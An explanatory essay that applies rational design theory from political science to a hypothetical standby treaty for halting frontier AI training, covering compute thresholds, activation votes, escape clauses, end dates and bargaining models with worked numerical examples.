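# Rational design theory and the terms of a standby treaty to halt AI training

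## What is a standby halt treaty, and what does rational design theory try to explain?

A standby halt treaty is an agreement that states would negotiate and ratify in advance but activate only if they had to. Its main duty, to stop training the most capable AI systems, would apply from activation, which might come years after signature or never. Rational design theory is a body of work in political science about why international agreements have the terms they do. Its central idea is that states choose terms to fit the problem they face, and its best-known claim is that they write more flexible agreements when they know less about the future. A treaty to halt AI training at an unknown date and for an unknown reason is close to the extreme case of that uncertainty.

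The main argument for preparing such a treaty early is that negotiating one during a crisis could take too long. Governments opened the main negotiation on the law of the sea in 1973 and finished the text in 1982, but it didn't take effect until 1994. A government that decides, after an accident or a frightening test result, that training of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) has to stop will not have two decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, argues in its *Summary* of a draft halt agreement that the political will for a halt may also be missing until a crisis or near miss creates it.

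Drafters of a standby treaty have to set its terms before they know which companies or countries will lead when the treaty is needed, or how developers will train models by then. The trigger could be an accident, a theft or a laboratory finding. The drafters also don't know how long a halt should last, since two months might be enough or it might take more than ten years.

### From signature to activation

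Treaties take effect in steps, and a standby treaty has one more step than usual. Signature shows that a government supports the agreed text and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. Ratification is the state's formal consent to the treaty's duties, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. Entry into force is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it. The text sets the condition for entry into force, often a certain number of ratifications. Years can pass between these steps. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force.

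In an ordinary treaty, the main duty starts at entry into force. In a standby halt treaty, entry into force starts only the binding part of a dormant phase, in which the parties owe each other preparatory duties such as reporting. A further step, activation, starts the active phase, when the halt applies.

The halt also needs a boundary so that it doesn't ban the training of small systems such as spam filters. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rules apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, 10,000 H100s take about 29 days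 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

Computation is an imperfect proxy for danger. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and inspectors can find and count the chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But as algorithms improve, developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold that was sensible when the treaty was signed may be far too high when it is activated. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues list start at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and one of them has the parties meet at least once a year to review the figure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work the review also covers, would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

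### A small example

Suppose the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands negotiate a standby halt treaty. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The treaty enters into force once all five ratify it. In the dormant phase, each party reports every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and declares where its large clusters of AI chips are. The active phase begins when four of the five, including the United States and China, vote for it. From then on, no party may conduct or permit a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

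The example treaty has no other terms. It has no end date, no way to suspend the halt or leave the treaty, no judge for disputes, and nobody with the power to change the threshold.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No standby halt treaty exists. There are drafts of halt agreements, including MIRI's, but MIRI's summary describes no dormant phase. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues comes closer, because under it a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development that posed unacceptable risks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, recommends a pact that is closer still, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

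The broadest diplomatic push comes from the United Nations. On November 23, 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Accounts differ on how much he asked for. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged member states to develop the framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place. According to the UN's own news text, which ran as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked them only to "begin discussions". The contents listed there include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not a halt, and Guterres said the aim was not to stop innovation. On November 24, he asked at the Security Council for common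 methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so any further work on the idea will fall to a successor.

A halt would depend more on Washington and Beijing. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The dialogue would also cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A dormant phase would need arrangements like these, but they fall far short of a promise to stop. President Trump seems not to want such a promise. In September he had AI executives sign an agreement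 focused mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) noted. In November he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The theory and what it explains

Rational design theory tries to explain what terms governments would choose for an international agreement, such as how they would fill in the blanks of the example treaty. It dates from 2001, when the journal *International Organization* devoted a special issue to it. The opening article, *The Rational Design of International Institutions* by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, set out the framework, and the other articles applied it to particular cases.

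Until then, scholars had argued mainly about whether international institutions matter at all. Koremenos and colleagues asked why institutions differ so much, for example in whether they admit nearly every state or only a handful, and whether members get one vote each or weighted votes. They argued that states design institutions to advance their own goals.

They concede that this might seem obvious, but constructivists and realists both dispute it. Constructivists see institutions as independent forces that spread norms, while realists see little in them beyond the power of the strongest members. Against the realists, Koremenos and colleagues point out that states fight hard over design and that the results last a long time. Japan and Germany, for example, still have modest roles in the UN because they have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that kept them off the Security Council.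 This persistence matters for a standby treaty, whose terms might go unused for years before anyone relied on them.

Koremenos and colleagues define an international institution as a set of "explicit arrangements" that international actors have negotiated and that require, forbid or permit certain conduct. The definition covers large organizations, and also rules such as diplomatic immunity that have no office or staff behind them. The example treaty would count as an institution even while dormant. The definition excludes tacit bargains, such as an unspoken understanding that American laboratories will slow down if Chinese ones do.

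The theory covers five features of institutions.

| Feature | What states decide | A case from the 2001 article | The same choice in the example treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may belong | The G-7 admits only rich countries | Whether India may join, and on what terms |
| Scope | Which issues the agreement covers | A 1965 US–Canada deal dealt only with trade in cars | Training alone, or chip exports and research too |
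| Centralization | Which tasks a single body performs for everyone | The International Monetary Fund collects and publishes members' balance-of-payments figures | Whether one agency checks the reports of training runs |
| Control | How members take collective decisions | Permanent members of the Security Council can veto resolutions | The vote that activates the halt |
| Flexibility | How the rules adjust to new circumstances | Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years | Whether the threshold can change, or the halt lapse |

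Flexibility is the feature that matters most here. Adaptive terms give a party relief within the existing rules, while transformative terms allow the parties to renegotiate the rules or let them lapse. A companion framework, legalization, measures how law-like an agreement is by how strongly it binds the parties, how precise its rules are and how much authority it gives to third parties.

Koremenos and colleagues explain the five features by looking at the problem the states are trying to solve. They describe that problem with four variables: distribution, enforcement, the number of actors, and uncertainty.

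A distribution problem arises when several agreements would work and the parties disagree about which to choose. Canada and the United States may know how many salmon their boats will catch on the west coast and still quarrel over each country's share. A halt to AI training freezes the ranking of states in AI, so the state in second place will care a great deal about when the halt starts. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second.

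An enforcement problem is the strength of each party's incentive to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues measure it by how much weight states would have to give the future for cooperation to hold, and a standard textbook game shows what they mean. Two states face the same choice every year. If both comply, each receives R. A state that cheats while the other complies receives T that year, after which the agreement collapses and both receive P every year, with T larger than R and R larger than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is therefore at least as good when

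δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the state must value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If the prize for cheating rises to T = 9, the minimum becomes 0.75. This minimum is a property of the issue, as Koremenos and colleagues stress, and does not measure how patient a given government is. If one secret training run could bring a very large advantage, the minimum would be close to 1.

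The "number of actors" covers everyone whose conduct affects the others, and also how unequal they are. Negotiators take this number as given, whereas they choose the treaty's membership. Many states have a stake in frontier AI, however many parties the example treaty lists.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Earlier theories of cooperation dealt with enforcement and the number of players. Koremenos and colleagues consider uncertainty their most important addition, and they classify it by what a state does not know.

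Uncertainty about the state of the world means that states do not know what their own acts, other states' acts or the agreement itself will lead to. A couple who book a garden in January for a July wedding cannot know whether it will rain. Several states claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but no one knows how much oil is there or what it will be worth, and any agreement among them would have to allow for that.

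Uncertainty about behavior means not knowing what others are doing. If two flatmates agree not to smoke indoors but are home at different times, neither can see whether the other is keeping the agreement. States that have promised not to develop biological weapons have a similar problem, because some of them cannot check whether the others are keeping the promise.

Uncertainty about preferences means not knowing what others want. Someone selling a used car does not know the most a buyer would pay, and the buyer has good reason not to say. In an arms competition, a government may not know whether its rival wants only security or also wants to expand. The rival's assurances help little, because an expansionist state would give the same ones.

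Real disputes mix these kinds of uncertainty. When European governments restricted imports of American beef from cattle treated with hormones, it was unclear whether they were protecting consumers' health or farmers' profits, which is uncertainty about preferences. At first it was also unclear whether the hormones were harmful, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. A panel appointed by the World Trade Organization later ruled that they posed no health threat. Labels would have let shoppers decide for themselves, but doubts about monitoring the labels were an obstacle, which is uncertainty about behavior.

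All of this differs from a distribution problem, though both can prolong a negotiation. When Japan and the United States worked together on a missile defense system, they did not know whether the research would succeed, but they were sure they would both share fully in the findings. The salmon negotiators had the opposite problem, which was how to divide the benefits.

A treaty term that helps with one kind of uncertainty may be useless against another. Koremenos and colleagues expect flexible terms to help states cope with uncertainty about the state of the world, but to do nothing to reduce uncertainty about behavior. In the example treaty, a clause for revising the threshold would help if 10²⁵ FLOP turned out to be the wrong number, but it would not help anyone discover a hidden data center.

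## Why should uncertainty make states write flexible agreements?

When governments don't know how events will turn out, binding themselves tightly is risky because the agreement may become burdensome or end up favoring a rival, but refusing to sign means losing the benefits of cooperation. Flexible terms make signing less risky, because the parties can start cooperating now and adjust the terms later.

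Koremenos and colleagues turned this reasoning into a conjecture, a testable claim that links one feature of a cooperation problem to one feature of an agreement. Five of the sixteen conjectures in their 2001 article concern how states design treaties when the future is uncertain.

| Label | Conjecture | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Flexibility rises with uncertainty about the state of the world | Parties can adjust after a shock |
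| F2 | Flexibility rises with the severity of the distribution problem | Parties fight less over terms that won't last |
| F3 | Flexibility falls as the number of actors rises | Changes take longer to negotiate |
| C2 | Centralization rises with uncertainty about the state of the world | One body can gather facts for everyone |
| V3 | Each state's control rises with uncertainty about the state of the world | A veto protects against decisions nobody foresaw |

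Control in V3 means a state's power to block outcomes it doesn't want.

### What the theory assumes

One of the four assumptions behind the conjectures is that states deliberately design institutions to advance their joint interests. Each institution is a compromise, so it may not match what any single government wanted.

Rational design theory also assumes a long shadow of the future, meaning that states care enough about their later dealings for cooperation to be possible. Koremenos and colleagues consider this normal among states as interdependent as modern ones, but they exclude crises, in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. That exclusion matters for a standby halt treaty, which governments would negotiate in calm conditions but might have to activate in a crisis.

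The theory also assumes that states must spend time and money to make and run an agreement, on top of what they spend doing what it requires. If two states agree to build a dam together, the cost of the agreement includes the talks and the administration but not the concrete. Uncertainty raises the cost of negotiating, because a contract that covers every contingency takes longer to write when there are more contingencies. The drafters of a halt treaty could never finish listing the right response to every future development in AI, so it would take less time and money to agree on a procedure for making changes later.

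Finally, Koremenos and colleagues assume that states are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff.

Each conjecture compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. F1 therefore means that an agreement on an uncertain subject will be more flexible than an otherwise identical one on a subject that states understand better. A treaty with 150 parties could still be rigid despite great uncertainty, because having more parties tends to make an agreement less flexible.

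### From uncertainty to flexibility

A calculation with invented numbers shows how F1 works. Suppose that joining a halt is worth 10 to a state if events go as expected. With probability p, something changes (perhaps a country outside the treaty catches up), and staying bound then costs the state 20. A flexible version of the treaty releases the state without loss when that happens. But this version costs 3 in every case, because the parties have to negotiate changes and check that nobody abuses the exceptions. On average, the two versions are worth

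rigid: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

flexible: 10(1 − p) − 3 = 7 − 10p.

The rigid treaty has the higher expected value when p is 0.05, at 8.5 against 6.5, and the flexible treaty does when p is 0.25, at 4.5 against 2.5. At p = 0.15 both average 5.5, but the rigid treaty yields either 10 or −20, while the flexible one yields either 7 or −3. A risk-averse state would therefore choose the flexible treaty at p = 0.15 and at somewhat lower values.

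F1 applies only to agreements that states find worth making. If p is 0.4 and the gain from cooperation is only 4 instead of 10, the rigid treaty is worth −5.6 and the flexible one −0.6, so the state does best to sign neither. Koremenos and colleagues similarly write that risk-averse states will avoid committing themselves to rigid institutions when uncertainty is high and the expected benefits are low. Flexibility becomes important when uncertainty is somewhat lower and the possible benefits are larger. Uncertainty therefore won't lead governments to sign a flexible halt treaty if they expect little from a halt.

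A more basic difficulty is that someone has to supply a value for p. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected in the same special issue that the project's "uncertainty" was really risk, with known outcomes and known probabilities. In the closing article of *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) accepted the criticism. Their framework does not cover cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or say how likely they are. But they replied that states do not build extensive institutions for problems they do not understand, and that negotiators spend much of their effort on reaching a shared understanding of the problem, as they did in the first years of talks on global warming. The drafters of a halt treaty would face both risk and this deeper uncertainty. They could estimate how fast algorithms will improve, but they could hardly put a probability on a kind of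 accident that no one has imagined.

### Relief within the rules, or new rules

An escape clause is the standard adaptive term. If steel imports from a few countries suddenly surge, a government can protect its steel industry for a while, and the trade agreement stays in force for everyone else. The clause is meant to isolate an unusual case before it damages the whole agreement. Renegotiation clauses and end dates are transformative terms.

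F1 does not indicate which kind of flexibility states will choose. In *Rational design in motion*, a study of the climate negotiations, Thompson (2010) suggested that the choice depends on whom the uncertainty affects. If it affects all parties, states need transformative terms, so that they can change the institution when they learn more. If it affects some parties much more than others, adaptive terms are enough, because a few states can depart from the rules while the rules stay in place.

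Both situations could arise under the example treaty. Better algorithms could make 10²⁵ FLOP far too high a threshold for all five parties, who would then have to change the number. If instead a cyberattack hit only Japan, and Japan wanted to train a new defensive model above the threshold, a temporary suspension for Japan would allow this, and the other four could keep the halt going.

Koremenos and colleagues use *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), signed by twelve governments, to illustrate transformative flexibility. The treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, protects freedom of research and bars new territorial claims while it is in force. It has no end date, but Article XII sets out two procedures for changing it.

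Under the procedure that has applied from the start, an amendment needs the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, which are the original twelve and any later members that do substantial research on the continent. The other procedure became available in June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force. It lets any consultative party call a conference to review the treaty. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority that includes more than half of the consultative parties.

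Koremenos and colleagues interpret the first thirty years as a learning phase. The parties met regularly, made some changes and extensions, including a later ban on resource extraction, and learned the agreement's burdens and benefits. After that, a state with a better idea of what it wanted could press for renegotiation, "this time under majority rule."

That phrase overstates the change, because a single consultative party can still block an amendment after 1991. A majority can approve an amendment, but it takes effect only once every consultative party has ratified it. If that has not happened within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The United Nations text has no other clause under which a party can simply choose to leave. A party that blocks an amendment now risks other members leaving the treaty.

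A standby halt treaty would offer fewer chances to learn. While it was dormant, the parties would gain experience of reporting training runs but not of stopping them. Koremenos found, in a formal model of renegotiation, that planning to renegotiate is less useful when other events obscure an agreement's effects. That could easily happen during a halt, when governments would struggle to tell whether the treaty had prevented an accident or none would have happened anyway.

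### Unequal gains and many parties

F2 applies even if states know exactly what an agreement will bring. It builds on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that a long shadow of the future discourages cheating but also makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the result for longer.

Suppose two states disagree about which should get one extra unit of gain each year, and each values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's. If the agreement lasts forever, the extra unit is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agreement lasts five years and the states then renegotiate, it is worth about 4.1, so the losing state gives up less than half as much and can try again in five years. According to Koremenos and colleagues, a series of shorter agreements can, under certain conditions, still deter cheating while avoiding the difficult bargaining over a single long one.

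By the same reasoning, a temporary halt would be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. Salib warns that China will not accept being permanently second. That warning applies less to a halt that ends on a known date, although a country that is behind might still object to losing those years.

F3, by contrast, is the conjecture that agreements become less flexible as the number of parties grows. Five parties form 10 pairs that could quarrel, while forty form 780. With more members, changing an agreement takes longer, and each party has more opportunity to hold out for a concession. Koremenos and colleagues expect these difficulties to grow faster than the benefits of flexibility. They note that commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7.

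The number of parties mainly affects terms that everyone must renegotiate. When renegotiation becomes too difficult, states may switch to an escape clause with a central body to monitor its use, or give a body the power to adjust the terms for everyone. The number of parties may hardly affect withdrawal clauses, since a state can leave without the others' agreement. If the example treaty grew from five parties to fifty, F3 would be a reason against renegotiating it every few years, but not against letting states withdraw.

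### Two other answers to the same uncertainty

States can also try to reduce their uncertainty, which is the idea behind C2. They can coordinate research, as they do in Antarctica, or share the cost of a research staff, as members of international economic organizations do. A central body can help even when states have reasons to hide or distort what they know, because it can structure how they exchange information. The five parties to the example treaty could set up a joint institute to measure each year how much computation a given capability requires. They would then have less reason to fear that 10²⁵ FLOP was the wrong threshold, and less need for a broad power to renegotiate it.

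Under V3, the uncertainty remains and states protect themselves through voting rules. Risk-averse states want to be able to stop a decision that harms them, especially if they can't foresee what decisions will come up. A veto gives that power to one state, and a supermajority rule gives it to a group. Koremenos and colleagues compare this with the way American legislators put a project in every member's district because none wants to risk being left out of a bare majority's program.

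The activation vote in the example treaty already gives the parties this kind of protection. The United States or China can block a halt alone, and any two of the other three can block it together. This should make all five more willing to sign, but it also makes the treaty more likely to stay dormant when most of them want to use it.

Control and flexibility overlap, because a state that uses an escape clause in effect vetoes a rule for itself while the others remain bound. Withdrawal is a more drastic way to avoid an unwanted outcome.

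### What flexibility costs and what it cannot do

States would put flexible terms in every agreement if those terms had no drawbacks. One drawback is that a government under pressure at home can read an escape clause more broadly than the drafters intended, and so benefit from the other states' restraint without showing any itself. For this reason, in Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause model from the special issue, a state that uses the clause has to accept some penalty.

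When an agreement comes up for renegotiation, a state that knows the others badly need it can refuse to renew it until they give it a larger share of the benefits. Economists call this hold-up. A halt would be especially exposed to it if it were due to expire while the danger was still acute, because the state least worried about the danger would have the most bargaining power.

Some agreements also work only because they are rigid. In the special issue's closing article, Koremenos and colleagues concede that their conjectures neglect this. Two contributors, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, had studied disputes in which one country pollutes and another suffers, such as pollution of the Rhine. If the victim pays the polluter to stop, each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised, so both prefer specific, binding terms. An institution that its members can change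 at will has little effect on what they do, but one they can't change gradually stops meeting their needs and may become unstable as pressure for change grows. Koremenos and colleagues regard balancing these risks as one of the hardest problems in institutional design.

Flexible terms can help states tolerate uncertainty about whether others comply, though they cannot reveal cheating. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war, also in the special issue, covers rules that soldiers apply on the battlefield, where outsiders often cannot tell what happened or who was responsible. Some slack in these rules keeps governments from retaliating constantly over apparent violations, including those that never took place. A halt treaty could likewise give a party time to explain an unusual surge in a data center's power use before the others respond. But if the surge came from a secret training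 run, the slack would also give the cheater more time. To detect violations, Koremenos and colleagues look to centralization, since a single body can collect information about what each state has done.

### Why F1 does not settle a design

States can often solve one problem in several ways. A government that can't meet an obligation might use an escape clause on its own authority, or it might have to ask a central body for relief. These arrangements are substitutes, though they distribute power very differently. A shallow agreement, one that requires little in the first place, is another possible substitute. Thompson points out that flexibility makes an agreement less burdensome and so partly replaces shallowness. Governments nervous about a strict halt could therefore keep it strict and add an escape clause, or leave out the clause and set the threshold so high that few training runs exceed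 it.

Postwar civil aviation shows how substitution complicates the conjectures. Governments were very uncertain about how air travel would develop, so C2 predicts a strong central body. John Richards, another contributor to the special issue, found that governments relied on vetoes instead. All countries had to agree on the fares for major routes. The case fitted V3 but not C2, apparently because the vetoes had already dealt with the problem.

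Other features support each other. An escape clause is safer with a central body that checks whether a state's reasons for using it are genuine. Flexible terms can also protect states from a central body, as Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021) argue about environmental agreements in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry*. Many of these agreements set up a conference of the parties, a standing body in which members take later decisions. Where some members are much more powerful than others, this body creates new uncertainty for the weaker ones about how the powerful will use it, and escape and withdrawal clauses offer them some protection. In the example treaty, the Netherlands might accept a council with power to lower the threshold only if it could leave when the council went too far.

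Treaty features can also conflict. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to restrict membership when the temptation to cheat is strong, and to widen it when they disagree about how to divide the gains. A treaty with both problems can't do both, so the drafters might keep membership small to limit cheating and add other issues to the bargain to help divide the gains. Vetoes can similarly conflict with flexibility. A veto over amendments protects each party from unwelcome changes, but it also makes the treaty harder to adjust after a shock.

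Suppose the five governments fear that 10²⁵ FLOP will be the wrong threshold by the time they need it. They could have the treaty lapse every five years and negotiate a new threshold, authorize a technical body to reset the threshold, or fix it and allow changes only by unanimous vote. Each design follows from one of the conjectures about uncertainty or their variants, but the designs would work very differently in an emergency. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explanation for when states would choose one design over another.

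John Duffield, a political scientist at Georgia State University, considered this a serious gap. He argued in *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (2003) that predicting which term would respond to which problem was perhaps the greatest contribution the framework could have made. He also criticized the framework for neglecting the power of the states involved and any existing institutions they could use. Koremenos and Snidal replied in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003) that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit, observable arrangements.

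Another of Duffield's objections applies directly to F1. Almost every international problem involves some uncertainty, and the framework provides no scale for measuring it. Duffield argued that unless a researcher can distinguish high uncertainty from low, uncertainty is effectively a constant and cannot explain why some agreements are more flexible than others.

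## When should a treaty have an end date?

Barbara Koremenos, who co-edited the 2001 special issue, made the claim about flexibility easier to test by focusing on one term, the end date, because anyone can check whether a treaty's text includes one. She also built two formal models of when states would want an end date.

Koremenos (2016) drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the typical agreement lasts for a fixed period. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. This fits poorly with the conventional view in international relations, which held that a state's promise is more credible when the state has made it harder for itself to back out.

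When an agreement ends, the cooperation often continues under a new one. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) gives the example of American sales of surplus crops to Taiwan. The two governments made four agreements in a little over a decade, ending in 1967. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and inedible tallow. Some of the later ones left out tobacco and tallow, and the total value went up, down and up again as conditions changed. It would be wrong to count the three expiries as failures, because the trading relationship was working well.

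### Learning from a first term

The first model in Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) describes an agreement whose gains may turn out to favor one side, though nobody knows in advance which. The parties find out by living with the agreement.

Reading notes on the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011) set out the simplest version, with two states and two periods. The states first bargain over how to divide the gains they expect. They then choose between one agreement covering both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. The single agreement spares them a second negotiation, but if the division turns out badly for one state, that state must accept it or face the consequences of breaking its word. With two short agreements, the states can use what they learned in the first period to correct the division in the second. Because they are risk-averse, the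 less they knew at the start, the more they value this correction.

How much the parties learn depends on what Koremenos calls noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. For an invented example (not from her paper), suppose the agreement's true yearly effect on a state is uncertain, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3, and other events shift the state's yearly results with a standard deviation of 1. Under the usual statistical assumptions, one year's results remove 3²/(3² + 1²), or 90 percent, of the uncertainty about the agreement, measured as variance. If the other events have a standard deviation of 6, one year removes only 20 percent and five years remove about 56 percent. Renegotiating after a year would then be mostly guesswork. The parties could wait longer, or they could avoid renegotiation by signing a permanent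 agreement at the start, which becomes more attractive in Koremenos's model as noise increases.

In the longer version of the model, the states choose between a permanent agreement and a temporary one followed by a permanent one. They are unsure at first how the agreement divides the gains. Because this does not change, they need to renegotiate only once, after they have learned it.

Koremenos tested this reasoning on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. These other countries had good reason to be unsure how the bargain would affect them, because they didn't know which of their neighbors would join or whether the treaty would hinder their nuclear industries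 or European integration. The United States and the Soviet Union argued with them at length over how long the treaty should last and eventually compromised, as Koremenos recounts in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book.

Under the compromise in Article X of the treaty, a conference would meet twenty-five years after entry into force to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The treaty entered into force on March 5, 1970, and the conference extended it indefinitely on May 11, 1995. By then, the parties could see that the treaty had not blocked European integration. Koremenos's longer model has the same sequence of a long trial followed by a permanent commitment.

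The learning model, however, omits bargaining. Many states without nuclear weapons valued the 1995 decision as leverage over the states that had them. They used it to secure a set of disarmament goals, including a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a stronger process for reviewing the NPT every five years. Once the extension was permanent, these states had little left to bargain with except the threat to withdraw.

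The NPT also shows how hard it is to learn from experience how well a treaty works. Far fewer countries had nuclear weapons in 1995 than many governments had feared in the 1960s. But the United States had promised to defend West Germany, Japan and other countries, which gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Even after 25 years, nobody could say exactly how much of the restraint was due to the treaty.

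### Insurance against later shocks

In the learning model, the parties are uncertain about something that stays the same. Koremenos's second model, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), deals with events after signature that change what the agreement is worth to each party. For example, a frost might destroy one country's coffee crop, or a new supplier might enter the market. An end date insures the parties against such shocks by limiting how long any of them has to live with a bad result, but it requires them to negotiate again. The model therefore predicts that states will choose end dates more often when uncertainty is high and they are more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is burdensome. These predictions held up in Koremenos's statistical test, although *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing agreements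 and institutions matter too.

The following calculation is an illustration, not Koremenos's own equation. Suppose shocks could move a state's yearly gain from a treaty up or down by about σ. Economists often approximate the resulting loss to a risk-averse state as (r/2)σ² a year, where r measures how much the state dislikes risk. Renegotiating removes this loss for the remaining years but itself causes a loss of k.

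Suppose r is 0.5, k is 10 and eight years are left. If σ is 3, the loss from being locked in is 0.25 × 9 × 8 = 18, which is more than k, so an end date is worth having. If σ is 1, the loss is only 2, and the parties would do better without an end date. The table shows results for other values of r, k and the years left.

| Risk aversion (r) | Size of shocks (σ) | Years left | Cost of being locked in | Cost of renegotiating (k) | Does an end date pay? |
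|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | No |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | No |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 20 | No |

The result depends heavily on the size of the shocks, σ, because the formula squares it. With r at 0.5, eight years left and k at 10, the answer changes when σ is about 2.2. A drafter who can't tell whether σ is 2 or 3 therefore can't tell whether the treaty should have an end date. Duffield complains that rational design theory has no scale for uncertainty, which is a practical problem here as well as an academic one.

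The calculation also assumes that renegotiation succeeds. Suppose the talks have a one-in-five chance of collapsing, and the state would lose 50 if they did. That adds 10 to the expected loss from having an end date, bringing it to 20, and the state then does better without one even when σ is 3. For a halt to AI training, a collapse could mean that every developer starts training again while the danger is still there, so the loss to use in place of 50 might be very large.

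The case for an end date is stronger when it lets states promise more than they otherwise would. Koremenos compares a series of coffee agreements, which each had an end date, to the international convention against racial discrimination, which has none. She says the coffee agreements arguably required a bigger change in what governments did, and that the United States may accept some permanent treaties because they are vague and require little. By this reasoning, governments that would refuse a strict permanent halt might accept a strict three-year one.

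### Bargaining over a long future

Koremenos's models explain why states might want to revisit an agreement. An end date may also help them reach one in the first place, because a long shadow of the future makes states bargain harder, although it also deters cheating. Fearon (1998) made this argument, which is the basis for F2, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favors a different one, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they wait. Once one gives in, the second phase begins, in which each state decides repeatedly whether to comply or cheat.

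If the states don't settle at once, the average delay in the first phase is

s / [d(1 + c₁ + c₂ − s)].

Here s is the yearly difference to each state between the better deal and the worse one, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to the two states of having no agreement. The discount rate, d, is low when states care a lot about the future. (Fearon writes it as r.)

In one of Fearon's examples, s is 1 and both costs are 5, so winning the dispute is worth 20 percent more than giving in. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the average delay is one year. At 5 percent it is two years, because the better deal is worth more in the long run and the states lose less by waiting for it. Fearon notes that the model also has solutions in which the states settle sooner.

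How much each state loses by having no agreement matters just as much. If that loss falls from 5 to 1 for each state and the discount rate is 10 percent, the average delay rises to five years. This is a problem for a standby halt treaty, because governments that negotiate in calm conditions lose little each day without one and so can hold out.

By the same logic, Fearon expects parties to agree sooner when cooperation will be useful for only a limited time, as when central banks try to support a currency. A treaty with an end date is slightly different, because the parties may want to go on cooperating after it expires. The end date makes the first negotiation easier only if they expect a real chance to change the terms later. If they assume that the first division of the gains will be the starting point for later ones, they will bargain almost as hard over a five-year treaty as over a permanent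 one.

The result also assumes that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, the standard models predict immediate agreement, no matter how much the states care about the future. If they don't know each other's costs, the theory gives no clear answer. Fearon accepts both points and claims only that a long future will sometimes lead to a costly standoff.

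Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested the idea in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* They used a random sample of agreements on various issues to test statistically whether those with an end date, or with a short expected life for some other reason, had taken less time to negotiate. Agreements without an end date had taken about twice as long. The researchers advise negotiators to include an end date if they want to finish sooner, and to leave it out if they prefer a more durable agreement and can accept the delay.

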